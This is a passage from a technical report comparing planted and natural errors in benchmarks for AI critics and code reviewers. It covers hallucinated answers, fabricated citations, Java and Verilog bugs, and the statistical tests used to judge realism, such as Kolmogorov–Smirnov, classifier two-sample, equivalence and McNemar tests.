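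Filtering changes the mix of error types again. *FLAWS* (2025) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro plant errors in scientific papers, and it counts how many of each type remained after each step of building the benchmark. The steps removed different types depending on which model had planted the errors. A comparison should use the final set, because the injector's raw output may have a different mix.

Using a model as the labeller is cheap but can distort the measured share of each error type. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-5 to name the type of planted errors, it was right for 64% of relation errors but only 17% of discourse-link errors. GPT-4o, given one example, identified 95% of the errors that added outside information and none of the discourse-link errors. Judges in *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a study of dialogue summaries, were also uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised added context and misattributed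 speakers well but did worse on most other types. Such uneven labelling could make an entire type seem absent from both the planted errors and the models' own errors.

### How much natural mixes differ from each other

*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for planted errors and three sets of natural ones in answering questions about Korean financial documents. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash planted 404 errors by making small changes to correct dialogues or by swapping in a refusal or irrelevant documents. The natural errors come from a field test of a deployed chatbot, where experts confirmed 224 hallucinations, and from new answers that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave in the benchmark's dialogues.

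| Error type | Chatbot | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the documents or dialogue | 20% | 4% | 15% | 39% |
| Adds unsupported content | 37% | 2% | 13% | 19% |
| Doesn't address the question | 9% | <1% | 3% | 19% |
| Refuses although the answer is there | 5% | 87% | 4% | 13% |
| Answers although the evidence is missing | 29% | 7% | 65% | 10% |
| *Distance from the planted mix* | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.55 | – |

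The planted mix is far from all three natural mixes, but the GPT-4o and Gemini mixes are even further from each other, at a distance of 0.83, so no single planted mix could match both. Some of this distance may come from the labelling, since GPT-5-mini judged these two models' answers. The share of questions without an answer in the documents also affects how often a model can make the last type of error. Cho and colleagues call their planted set a controlled stress test and don't present it as a copy of any real service's errors. It can still be used to compare critics on each error type, but an overall catch rate would need to be reweighted to match the error mix of the model being checked.

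### Invented citations

Citations have features that a program can measure directly, such as the number of authors. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built a benchmark of 2,526 bibliography entries for testing tools that detect false references. They planted most of the false entries, either by using rules to change fields in real entries or by asking a language model to invent a paper. Their reference set of natural errors is 108 false citations that audits had found in published papers.

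For nine types of false citation, they used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare planted and real entries on title length, number of authors and year. For each value, the test computes the share of each sample at or below it, and the statistic *D* is the largest gap between the two shares. If 70% of real entries have at most three authors, compared with 45% of planted ones, and no other cutoff gives a larger gap, *D* is 0.25. Like the total variation distance, *D* ranges from 0 to 1.

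The tests found no significant difference for six of the nine types. The other three differed mainly in the number of authors, which averaged two to three for real entries and three to four for planted ones. But each type had only about 5 to 20 real entries. With 10 real entries and 50 planted ones, for example, *D* has to exceed about 0.47 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would usually miss a gap of 0.25.

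For this reason, Kim and colleagues do not claim that the planted and real entries are equivalent. They say that showing equivalence would take a much larger real set and an equivalence test, which can show that a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The three features may not matter much. A simple classifier that used them and five others to separate false citations from valid ones was right 58.8% of the time, while always guessing the more common label was right 54.2% of the time.

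The rule-changed entries differed greatly from the real false citations in a less superficial feature, the number of wrong fields. Only 13% of the rule-changed entries had more than one wrong field, compared with 79% of the real false citations. Counting error types can't show this difference, because each entry has a single type label however many fields are wrong. False entries with several wrong fields were also easier to catch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 95% of them, compared with 88% of those with one wrong field, and a rule-based checker caught 100%, compared with 75%.

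GPT-5.1 detected 0.66 of the model-written entries and 0.85 of the rule-changed ones. Kim and colleagues describe these rates as comparable, but both groups are planted, so the rates don't show how planted entries compare with real ones. GPT-5.1 detected 0.89 of the real false citations, close to its rate for the rule-changed entries. The 0.89 rate comes from only 46 entries, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.95. The two rates could also be close because opposite effects cancel out, for example if real entries have more wrong fields but each one is harder to spot.

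The natural mix of citation errors is uncertain. Kim and colleagues also converted a hand-checked collection of journal citations that ChatGPT had written in 2023. Of the 169 false ones, 139 referred to papers that don't exist. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) sorted unverified citations by how closely their titles resembled a real one. It classed 58.3% as probably real papers, 31% as corrupted versions of real titles, 4.7% as loosely based on real work and 6.0% as outright fabrications. Newer models may distort real citations more often and invent fewer, but the two studies also define errors differently. An invented title can resemble a real one by accident, and a citation classed as "probably real" may not be an error.

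### Java exceptions

Eslamloo and Roy (2026) had far more data for their comparison in *RXSynth*. They created 4,275 Java methods (short units of code) with planted bugs, each paired with a repaired version. The bugs cause runtime exceptions, which are failures that occur while a program is running, such as when it tries to use an object that doesn't exist. The natural reference set is 170 human-written bugs from public collections of developers' fixes, so it can't show whether the planted bugs resemble a model's own.

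The injector, Claude Opus 4.7, received one or two real bugs with their repairs and wrote a new method with the same kind of mistake. Most prompts also gave a target length. The main comparison leaves out 13 real bugs, mostly in unusually long methods, because the generator had difficulty reproducing methods like these in early trials.

Eslamloo and Roy report *D* together with Cliff's delta. To calculate delta, compare every planted value with every real one. Delta is the share of these pairs in which the planted value is larger, minus the share in which it is smaller. It runs from −1 to 1, and by a common convention anything between −0.147 and 0.147 is negligible. Four of the seven structural features they measured were:

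| Feature | Planted median | Real median | *D* | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 174 | 160 | 0.067 | −0.01 |
| Statements | 16 | 13 | 0.108 | +0.07 |
| Nesting depth | 2 | 2 | 0.071 | −0.02 |
| Parameters | 2 | 2 | 0.160 | +0.09 |

All seven deltas were negligible. With samples of this size, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect a *D* of about 0.11, and only the number of parameters had a larger *D*.

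A delta near 0 shows only that neither side tends to have larger values. If half of the real methods had 5 lines and half had 50, while every planted method had 20, delta would be 0 even though no planted method matched a real one in length. *D* would be 0.5, so it is worth reporting both.

The planted bugs did not always match the real ones. When Eslamloo and Roy added the 13 excluded bugs back, all seven features differed detectably. The injector kept the length of short examples, but when an example had more than 25 statements, the new method typically had about 81% as many. Pooling the exception types also hid differences between them, as a coarse taxonomy does. For bugs that read past the end of a piece of text, methods with planted bugs had a median of 170 tokens and those with real bugs had 233, with a delta of −0.72.

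The planted methods also lacked some of the ordinary code that surrounds a real bug. Eslamloo and Roy counted 13 language constructs within each exception type, which gave 85 usable comparisons. Eleven showed a detectable difference, and in all of them the planted code had fewer of the construct. For example, methods with planted null-pointer bugs averaged 0.07 type conversions, compared with 0.46 for methods with real ones. The planted code had no detectable shortage of the constructs that directly cause each exception. A critic tested on the planted methods would therefore have less irrelevant code to search through.

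Some of the structural match is by design. The researchers chose Claude Opus 4.7 from six candidates because its trial output was closest to real null-pointer bugs on six structural measures, and they told it how long most methods should be. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o, methods written without real examples had a median of 3 statements, compared with 9 in the real bugs, and *D* was 0.63. With examples and target lengths, the median rose to 9 and *D* fell to 0.20. This prompting clearly helps with length, but a match on features the team selected for is weak evidence of a match on other features.

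The planted methods used 1.43 lines per statement, compared with 1.75 in the human code. This difference is harder to interpret when testing critics of AI-written code, because the reference code is human. If models usually write this densely, the planted bugs could be closer to models' own bugs than to human ones in this respect.

### Differences within a type

Planted errors can match the type frequencies of real errors perfectly and still differ from them in subtlety. When GPT-4o planted answers that didn't address the question in K-FinHallu, they tended to be clearly off-topic. Gemini 2.5 Flash instead used a nearby fact from the same document, such as the date a regulation took effect when the question asked when monitoring would begin. GPT-5 detected 82% of GPT-4o's errors of this type and 41% of Gemini's. Switching the injector from GPT-4o to Gemini would therefore halve the detection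 rate for this type, even with the same number of errors.

The same type of error can also have different causes. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) finds that both people and models add information from outside the source when they summarize. People more often add it deliberately to provide context, while models more often make it up. If a team used human summaries as its natural reference and counted all outside information as error, this type could make up the same share of planted and natural errors even though much of what people added was true.

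*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that errors in long summaries tend to cluster toward the end. An injector that spreads the same errors evenly would put too many near the beginning, so a critic that catches early errors more reliably than late ones would score better on planted errors than on errors models make.

Planted errors may also fit poorly with the text around them. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that measure how close an answer's meaning is to the source documents. One set of false answers came from swapping answers between unrelated questions, and the detectors separated these from correct answers without any false alarms. On HaluEval, where the false answers stay on topic and sound plausible, the detectors could catch the errors only by flagging every correct answer as well. The paper calls HaluEval's errors real, but HaluEval's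 makers obtained most of them by asking ChatGPT to write false answers. The two tests therefore mostly compare crude planting with skilful planting, and a taxonomy could give both kinds of false answer the same label.

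## WitnessGym and SWE-Synth: asking judges to tell planted bugs from real ones

The comparisons of citations and Java methods covered only features the researchers had thought to measure. Another approach is to show planted and natural errors to a judge and count how often it correctly identifies which are planted. The judge can be a person, a language model or a trained classifier, and it can use any difference it detects.

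### Training a classifier to name the source

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, worked out the theory of a test that trains a classifier for this purpose. For planted and natural errors, it has five steps:

1. Pool equal numbers of planted and natural errors and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle the pool and set part of it aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the source.
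4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the part set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance, which is 50%.

If both sources have the same distribution, the classifier can only guess, and the number of test items it gets right out of *n* behaves like the number of heads in *n* coin flips. Its accuracy has a standard error of 1/(2√*n*). With 400 test items that is 2.5 percentage points, so chance would produce an accuracy above about 54% only 5% of the time.

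Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the test on machine-learning conference papers. When both samples came from the same topic category, a small neural network wrongly reported a difference in 0.2% of trials. When the categories differed, it found the difference every time, with test sets of 138 to 394 papers.

Planted and natural errors may differ much less than two research topics do. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% has a 26% chance of giving a significant result with 100 test items, 64% with 400 and 94% with 1,000. Errors used for testing can't also be used for training, and a classifier trained on little data is usually less accurate. A team with only 100 natural errors could therefore easily miss a real difference.

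When the test finds a difference, the classifier's most confident correct answers suggest what that difference is. If most of them are for planted bugs with a reversed condition, for example, the injector probably plants that kind too often.

### Why accuracy gives only a lower bound

The accuracy of a judge says something exact about the total variation distance between the two sources. Suppose the judge answers "planted" for a share *b* of the planted errors and a share *a* of the natural ones. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on each source, is

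½ (*b* + 1 − *a*) = ½ + ½ (*b* − *a*).

The difference *b* − *a* compares how often the two sources produce the errors that this judge calls planted. The total variation distance is the largest such difference that any judge could achieve. To achieve it, a judge would answer "planted" for exactly those errors that are more common in the planted set. So the best possible balanced accuracy is ½ + ½ TV, and any judge's accuracy implies

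TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1.

In the example with three error types, wrong operators made up 20% of the natural errors and 60% of the planted ones, and the other two types were more common among the natural errors. The best rule is to answer "planted" for every wrong operator and "natural" for everything else. This rule is correct for 60% of the planted errors and 80% of the natural ones, or 70% on average, which matches ½ + ½ × 0.40.

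Low accuracy doesn't put an upper limit on the distance between the two sources. A judge who flips a coin will be right half the time even when the sources have nothing in common. A judge with 50% accuracy has failed to find a difference, and a better judge might find one.

An example from physics shows how much the judge matters. Gravitational-wave detectors record short bursts of noise called glitches, and *Time-Domain Synthesis of Gravitational-Wave Detector Glitches using Class-Conditional Derivative Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) describes a model that generates artificial ones. A neural network told real glitches from generated ones with 95.7% accuracy, which implies a distance of at least 0.91. When the researchers added the glitches to realistic detector noise, the network's accuracy fell to 66.0%, which implies a distance of at least 0.32. A simple linear classifier scored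 58.9% on the same noisy data, which implies a distance of at least 0.18. Surrounding code may similarly make a planted bug harder to recognise in a large program than in a ten-line function.

Balanced accuracy also corrects for unequal group sizes. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) proves that when real and generated samples have the same distribution, no classifier can be more accurate than one that always picks the larger group. If 80% of the errors are planted, that classifier has an ordinary accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

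A judge can help bound the distance without guessing the source. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) compares ordinary image classifiers' error rates on real and generated images. The largest gap is another lower bound on the distance, as a gap between a critic's catch rates on planted and natural errors would be. This bound can be uninformative too. On one set of clothing images, it couldn't clearly separate four generators.

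### Flawed answers on both sides

Both groups in the test must contain errors. Otherwise, as with OpenAI's tamper discriminators, nobody can tell whether a judge noticed the mistakes or something artificial about them. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has this problem. The researchers corrupted steps in models' reasoning, and a simple classifier that read the models' internal activity separated the corrupted runs from the originals almost perfectly. They hoped the classifier had detected a hidden ability to correct mistakes, but acknowledge that it may have reacted to the style of the corrupted text.

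How researchers divide the data can also distort the result. In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) studied a large set of multiple-choice questions whose correct options came from real documents and whose wrong options were written by a model. Xin tested whether classifiers could tell the two apart using five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words. The measure was *AUC*, the chance that a classifier scores a random item from one group higher than a random item from the other, with 0.5 being chance level. The better classifier, which combined many decision trees, reached 0.562 overall but only 0.416 on code.

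A score that far below 0.5 is odd, because a classifier with nothing to learn should score about 0.5. In all ten code questions Xin inspected, the wrong option was a copy of the right one with a single change, such as `<` turned into `>`. Xin concludes that the options were too similar to separate, but the way the data was split may also have contributed. A classifier that remembers its training examples will call a correct option in the test set model-written if the training set contains altered copies of it with that label. A simpler classifier that is much less able to memorise examples scored 0.503 on code, which fits this explanation.

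The opposite can happen when an injector plants many bugs in a few programs and the natural bugs come from other programs. If bugs from one program appear in both training and test data, the classifier can score well just by recognising the program. To avoid both problems, all versions of a source text and all planted variants of one bug should stay on the same side of the split.

### 700 planted bugs and 700 historical ones

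Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) used language models as judges in *WITNESSGYM*. WitnessGym is a set of 1,300 planted bugs in six Java projects, used to test whether coding agents can write a test that makes the program visibly fail when given a report of a bug and its location.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 planted the bugs. For each one, it received a bug type, a list of functions that an existing test runs, and instructions to make that test fail with a small, realistic change. The ten bug types came from a public library of code checks. After successfully planting a bug, the model restructured the surrounding code in 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps, for example by adding a helper function. The team kept the result only if the test still exposed the bug.

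To test whether the bugs looked real, Qi and colleagues sampled 700 of them and matched each with a historical bug from the same project that involved a code change of similar size. They also considered the broad category of bug and the number of files changed. The historical bugs came from the projects' records of past fixes, so most or all of them were human mistakes. Because a fix turns faulty code into working code, the team reversed the historical changes so that the changes in both groups turned working code into faulty code.

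The judges, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw the changes in a standard format without dates or commit messages. In one task, a judge estimated the probability that a single change was planted, three times for each change. In the other, it chose the more realistic change from a matched pair, once in each left-right order.

| Task | Judge | Correct | Accuracy | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
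| Single change | GPT-5.6-Terra | 2,173 of 4,200 | 51.74% | 50.14–53.38% |
| Single change | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,189 of 4,200 | 52.12% | 50.52–53.69% |
| Pair | GPT-5.6-Terra | 723 of 1,400 | 51.64% | 49.07–54.21% |
| Pair | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 730 of 1,400 | 52.14% | 49.64–54.64% |

The intervals allow for the fact that judgments of the same change, or of variants of the same bug, are not independent.

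### Testing for equivalence

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two sources are alike, as Kim and colleagues recognised with their citations. In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin in advance and start by assuming that the difference is at least that large. They can claim equivalence only if the data rule out a difference of that size or larger.

Qi and colleagues set the margin at five percentage points on either side of chance. They ran two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against an accuracy of 55% or more and one against 45% or less. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%. The lower limit is necessary because a judge that is reliably wrong can still tell the sources apart and has only swapped their labels.

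All four intervals in the table are within the range, so both judges met the criterion. Qi and colleagues report that they could not establish equivalence on one additional measure, the AUC for Claude's probability estimates on pairs. Its interval was 0.495 to 0.553, with the upper end slightly above the limit of 0.55.

Both intervals for single changes also lie entirely above 50%, so the judges did slightly better than chance. This is consistent with the equivalence result, which is only that their advantage was smaller than five points. An accuracy of 55% on single changes would imply a distance of at least 0.10. The same accuracy on pairs would imply a distance of at least about 0.05, because seeing two changes side by side gives the judge more information.

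The choice of margin can decide the outcome. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tests how models handle contradictory documents, and compares 27 natural contradictions with 282 synthetic ones. It reports statistical equivalence because the 95% intervals for two measures of performance were within ±0.2. For recognising contradictions, the difference was −0.038 with a *p*-value of 0.12. If that came from a standard test, the 90% interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.00, which is well within a margin of 20 percentage points but not within the five-point margin that Qi and colleagues used. With a 20-point margin, the two kinds of contradiction could count as equivalent even if a critic did 15 points worse on one than on the other.

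### Inconsistent judges

In the WitnessGym study, each judge read the same changes three times and, for about 60% of them, did not give the same answer all three times. Such random variation pulls accuracy toward 50% and can hide a difference that the judge partly detects.

Taking the majority of the three answers reduces the variation. From the counts Qi and colleagues report, GPT-5.6-Terra's majority answer was right for 754 of the 1,400 changes, or 53.9%, and Claude's for 751, or 53.6%. Treating the changes as independent gives 90% intervals of about 51.7–56.0% and 51.5–55.8%. Both intervals extend above 55%, and allowing for related changes would widen them. The majority vote wasn't part of the original plan, so it doesn't overturn the planned result. But it shows that the same judges, used a little more efficiently, would not have met the criterion.

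The judges also had some preference for the change on the left, which Claude chose 54.7% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders balances this out. In about a third of pairs, the judge picked a different change when the order was reversed, and these pairs always count as half right. Even when the judges picked the same change both times, they did little better than guessing. GPT-5.6-Terra was right in 251 of 479 such pairs (52%) and Claude in 240 of 450 (53%).

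### Positive controls

A judge that hasn't understood the task will score 50% and make any planted errors look realistic. To guard against this, Qi and colleagues included *positive controls*, cases with a known difference that a competent judge should find. In 100 of the pairs, they added unnecessary helper functions, redundant wrappers or unnatural comments to the planted change. GPT-5.6-Terra was right in 92.0% of these judgments and Claude in 84.5%, both above the required 80%.

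The controls rule out a judge that answers at random, but they don't show that the judges would notice anything subtle. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), models could often tell that a model's reasoning had been changed when researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest. But detection fell below chance for every model when the inserted sentence was about the problem and didn't follow from the previous steps.

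The average score could also hide a minority of obviously artificial bugs. Suppose that 5% of the planted changes were as conspicuous as the controls and the other 95% were impossible to tell from historical ones. GPT-5.6-Terra would then be right in 0.05 × 92% + 0.95 × 50% = 52.1% of pairs, which is close to its actual score. Even if 11% of the changes were that conspicuous, its expected accuracy would be below 55%. Controls of graded difficulty would better show how small a difference the judges can detect.

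### What a trained classifier might find

The judges had only instructions, with no labelled examples, and saw each change or pair in a fresh session. They could therefore judge whether a particular bug looked artificial, but could not notice that the injector used some kinds of bug too often.

This matters because WitnessGym has an unusual mix of bugs. In 688 of its 1,300 cases (53%), the bug reverses or weakens a condition that guards a piece of code. Qi and colleagues made many more bugs of this type because they used it in their experiments on other factors. The sample of 700 was stratified by bug type, so it should contain a similar share. If 15% of the historical bugs were of this type, a classifier could reach a balanced accuracy of ½ (53% + 85%) = 69% by labeling every faulty guard condition as planted. That would prove a distance of at least 0.38, even if each bug looked natural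 on its own.

Matching removes other differences before the judges see the changes. For faulty guard conditions, the average planted change grew from 65 lines after one restructuring step to 244 after ten. If historical changes are usually shorter, judges could tell the two groups apart by length alone in an unmatched sample, but matching removes most of that difference. This is reasonable when the aim is to find traces of artificial editing. But a critic given the whole benchmark will also see the long changes, so the result can't show that the benchmark's bugs are representative.

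Whether a change mostly adds or removes code might be another clue. A developer often fixes a bug by adding a check, so reversing the fix removes code, while the restructuring steps in WitnessGym mostly add code. A trained classifier would probably learn this difference quickly, even if the changes had the same total size.

Qi and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two judges and this way of presenting the changes. They state that the results don't show that planted and historical bugs are equivalent in general. Like the Java exceptions in RXSynth, the historical bugs can't show whether the planted ones resemble a model's own.

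No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a classifier to separate planted errors from mistakes that models made on their own. A fair test would need both kinds of error on the same tasks. Researchers could have a model attempt each task many times, keep some wrong answers as natural errors, and plant errors in some of the correct ones. Otherwise, the natural errors would come mostly from hard tasks and the planted ones from easy tasks, since planting an error requires a correct answer.

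### Eleven people and 377 answers

In *SWE-Synth*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) used human judges. They were building a collection of bugs for training models to repair software. To produce a bug, they removed the body of a function or the methods of a class from a working program and asked Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open-weight model, to rewrite the missing code from the remaining description. They kept the new version if it made at least one test fail.

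Pham and colleagues call these bugs synthetic, but the model produced them while attempting to write correct code. In one example, its code didn't handle invalid input to a decoding function. By this report's definitions, these are natural or semi-natural errors. The comparison set came from issues reported on GitHub, so the study is closer to comparing model mistakes with human mistakes than planted errors with natural ones.

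Eleven people with Python experience labelled bugs as real or synthetic. They saw the faulty code, a working fix, the error log and a short description by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Answered "synthetic" | Answered "real" | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic bugs | 83 | 101 | 45.1% |
| Real bugs | 68 | 125 | 64.8% |

The judges were right in 208 of 377 answers, or 55.17%. Pham and colleagues describe this as only slightly above random guessing and conclude that people found planted and real bugs hard to tell apart. If the answers were independent, guessing would give an average of 188.5 correct with a standard error of 9.7, so 208 would be two standard errors above chance, just significant at the 5% level. But each person gave about 34 answers, and one person's answers may be correlated, which would make the evidence weaker than this calculation suggests.

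The table also gives a lower bound on the distance. Participants answered "synthetic" for 45.1% of the synthetic bugs and 35.2% of the real ones. The difference is 0.099 (95% interval roughly 0 to 0.20), so the best estimate is that the distance is at least about 0.10. The 90% interval for balanced accuracy is about 51% to 59%. This result would fail the equivalence test by the WitnessGym study's standard, but the sample is too small to tell whether there is a difference.

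Participants wrongly labelled 55% of the synthetic bugs as real, but they answered "real" 60% of the time overall. Someone guessing at that rate would have mislabelled 60% of the synthetic bugs. The error rate on synthetic bugs alone is therefore weak evidence of realism. A better measure is the gap between how often participants answered "real" for real bugs and for synthetic ones.

Claude's descriptions could have made the bugs harder to tell apart by making them sound more alike than they were. The fixes shown to participants could have made it easier, because a coding agent repaired the synthetic bugs in SWE-Synth, while developers repaired the real ones. Participants might have recognised the style of the repair instead of anything about the bug. The study also had no positive controls, so inattention could explain some of the wrong answers.

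A critic of AI-written code should be trained on models' mistakes rather than people's, so the difference, if it is real, isn't necessarily a fault.

### Plausible errors in the wrong proportions

Some studies ask judges which error is more realistic without asking where it came from. In *DebugBench*, Tian, Ye and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 plant 18 types of bug in solutions to programming puzzles. They compared the planted bugs with those in QuixBugs, a set of 40 short programs from the Quixey Challenge contest. For each QuixBugs program, they picked planted bugs of the same type in the same language and asked two models which bug was more likely to occur in practice.

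GPT-4 chose the planted bug in 57.1% of 420 comparisons and the QuixBugs bug in 42.6%. Claude 3 Sonnet chose the planted bug in 53.1%. Tian and colleagues conclude that their bugs don't differ significantly from real ones and are more realistic in this comparison.

GPT-4's preference for the planted bugs suggests that the two sets have different distributions, since a judge would have no reason to prefer either set if they were identical. Guessing that the bug GPT-4 found more realistic was the planted one would be right about 57% of the time. That is nearly three standard errors above chance if the comparisons are independent, but they aren't fully independent because each QuixBugs program appears several times. GPT-4 had also planted the bugs, so it may have preferred errors that match its own idea of a typical mistake.

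The comparison also left out three of the 14 bug types in QuixBugs, including missing lines and missing function calls, which have no counterpart in DebugBench. Leaving them out hides that the injector didn't cover them. QuixBugs is also a doubtful reference set for natural bugs, since its bugs come from a debugging contest and may not be mistakes that anyone made while writing a program.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), a later study, used bugs from DebugBench as its examples of natural bugs. Expert judges saw 100 of these and 100 newly planted bugs, and guessed whether each had occurred naturally or a model had injected it. The researchers found no evidence that they could reliably tell the two sets apart. But GPT-4 planted the DebugBench bugs, so the result shows at most that two sets of planted bugs look alike.

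Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, measured plausibility and the mix of error types. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote faulty solutions to 37 beginners' exercises, each with one logical error that a student might make. The natural reference set was real students' faulty solutions. Two of the researchers labelled 196 model-written and 205 student solutions without knowing who or what had written each one.

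The judges took 164 of the 196 model-written solutions (83.7%) for student work. They also rated the model's errors as more authentic than the students' own, at 4.27 compared with 3.78 on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper doesn't give the share of student solutions they recognised as human, so the 83.7% has the same weakness as the 55% in the SWE-Synth study. The judges couldn't tell the sources apart if they also took 84% of the student solutions for student work, but they could to some extent if they took nearly all of them for student work.

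The mix of errors was clearly different:

| Error type | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Off-by-one or edge case | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstood task or method | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Wrong use of built-in methods | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Variable scope | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Data type | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Infinite loop | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Other, including several errors at once | 28.3% | 7.1% |

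The distance between the two columns is 0.34. Keramati and colleagues explain that the rating scale rewarded errors that looked like a single, recognisable misconception. The model had instructions to produce such errors, while real students often made several mistakes at once or chose the wrong approach. A program that used only the error type, and answered "model" for the types in the first three rows of the table, would have a balanced accuracy of about 67%.

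## Hardware code and variable-misuse bugs: the same reviewer on planted and real bugs

Planted errors can have the wrong mix of types, or look artificial to a judge, without changing a critic's score. To check, researchers can give the same critic planted and real errors and compare its catch rates.

Comparing a reviewer's scores on planted and real bugs works only if little else differs between the two sets. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) had five models review 100 code changes with planted bugs and 50 with real bugs from public repositories. They scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of known bugs found. The best model's F1 fell from 0.847 on planted bugs to 0.066 on real ones. But the median change was 5 lines long for planted bugs and 117 for real ones. All the changes under 10 lines had planted bugs,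 and all those over 50 lines had real ones. Only about ten changes were in between, and about two of those had real bugs. The study therefore can't separate the effect of using real bugs from the effect of longer code.

### Changing only the bug

A *substitution design* avoids this problem by holding the reviewer and the surrounding material fixed:

1. Take a task with a correct solution.
2. Obtain two faulty solutions to the same task, one with a natural error and one with a planted error.
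3. Show the critic each faulty solution separately, with the same task description and instructions.
4. Show it the correct solution too, to measure false alarms.
5. Subtract the catch rate on natural errors from the catch rate on planted ones.

If a critic catches 90% of the planted errors and 70% of the natural ones, a team that tested it only on planted errors would overestimate its catch rate on natural errors by 20 percentage points. The correct solution acts as a control. If the critic's false alarm rate on it also differs a lot between the two halves of the study, something besides the bug has changed.

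### Forty-two hardware designs with two bugs each

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) used this setup to test reviewers of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Each item has a written specification, a correct module (a unit of hardware code) and a faulty one. Forty-two designs have two faulty modules, one with a real bug and one with a planted bug.

Both kinds of bug come from *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (Zhu and Ranawat, 2026). The real bugs in these 42 designs are all mistakes by versions of the language model Qwen2.5-Coder. The models wrote each module from its specification, and the result compiled but failed the tests. The planted bugs are *mutants*, copies of the correct module with one small change made by a rule. Some rules swap + with −, "equal" with "not equal", "and" with "or", or the two branches of a choice. Others shift a constant by one or reverse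 the condition for a reset.

Tests found the real bugs, so a person didn't have to notice them, unlike the bugs that raters found in ChatGPT's answers. But the bugs found by tests all come from one family of older models, and a newer model might make different mistakes.

Twelve models reviewed the modules one at a time, without running them, and judged each to be correct or buggy. Over the 42 designs, that makes 504 judgments of each kind:

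| | Real bugs | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty modules accepted as correct | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Correct modules rejected | 22% | 21% |

The reviewers missed 28 real bugs and nine mutants, or about three times as many real bugs. Ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than mutants. GPT-4.1 missed one of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one mutant and no real bugs. The gap doesn't depend on Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest reviewer, which missed nine real bugs and four mutants. The other eleven models missed 19 real bugs and five mutants.

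The correct modules were the same in both halves, and the reviewers rejected them at nearly the same rate (22% and 21%), so they were probably not just stricter when they reviewed the mutants. The small difference also roughly indicates how much verdicts vary on the same code.

A team that tested these reviewers on mutants would estimate that they catch 98% of bugs, when they catch 94% of the real ones. The gap is only four percentage points, but the team would underestimate the number of bugs the reviewers miss by a factor of three.

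The substitution changed the surrounding code as well as the bug. A mutant is the reference solution with one edit, while Qwen wrote all of each module with a real bug. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is easy to see, whereas a model's mistake is part of code written to look right. The reviewers might also find Qwen's code harder to follow for reasons unrelated to the bug. To separate these effects, researchers could repair Qwen's module with the smallest possible edit and then plant a mutation in the repaired version.

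### McNemar's test

The same model judged both bugs in each design, so the results come in pairs. *McNemar's test* uses this pairing. Let *m* be the number of pairs in which the model missed both bugs. The 504 pairs then divide up as follows:

| | Mutant caught | Mutant missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real bug caught | 467 + *m* | 9 − *m* |
| Real bug missed | 28 − *m* | *m* |

The test uses only pairs in which the model caught one bug and missed the other, because pairs in which it caught both or missed both don't show which kind is harder. If both kinds were equally hard, the model would be as likely to catch only the planted bug as only the real one. The *p*-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

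Mahmud reports a *p*-value below 0.001 but doesn't report *m*. If the models never missed both bugs in a pair, the split would be 28 to 9 and the two-sided *p*-value 0.003. If they missed the real bug in every pair where they missed the mutant, the split would be 19 to 0 and the *p*-value 0.000004. The reported *p*-value implies that they missed both bugs in at least three pairs.

Mahmud used the exact McNemar test, which is conservative. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that even with 100 pairs, the exact test's false positive rate was barely above 3%, below the intended 5%.

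A more serious problem is that the coin flips aren't independent. The 504 pairs come from only 42 designs, and one tricky bug can fool many models at once. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* deals with a similar problem, because each patient and relative in that study answered several questions. It uses an adjusted test that adds up the results within each group first. Here a group is a design. Let *dₖ* be the number of models that missed the real bug in design *k*, minus the number that missed the mutant. Since twelve models reviewed every design, the statistic simplifies to

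χ² = (Σ *dₖ*)² / Σ *dₖ*².

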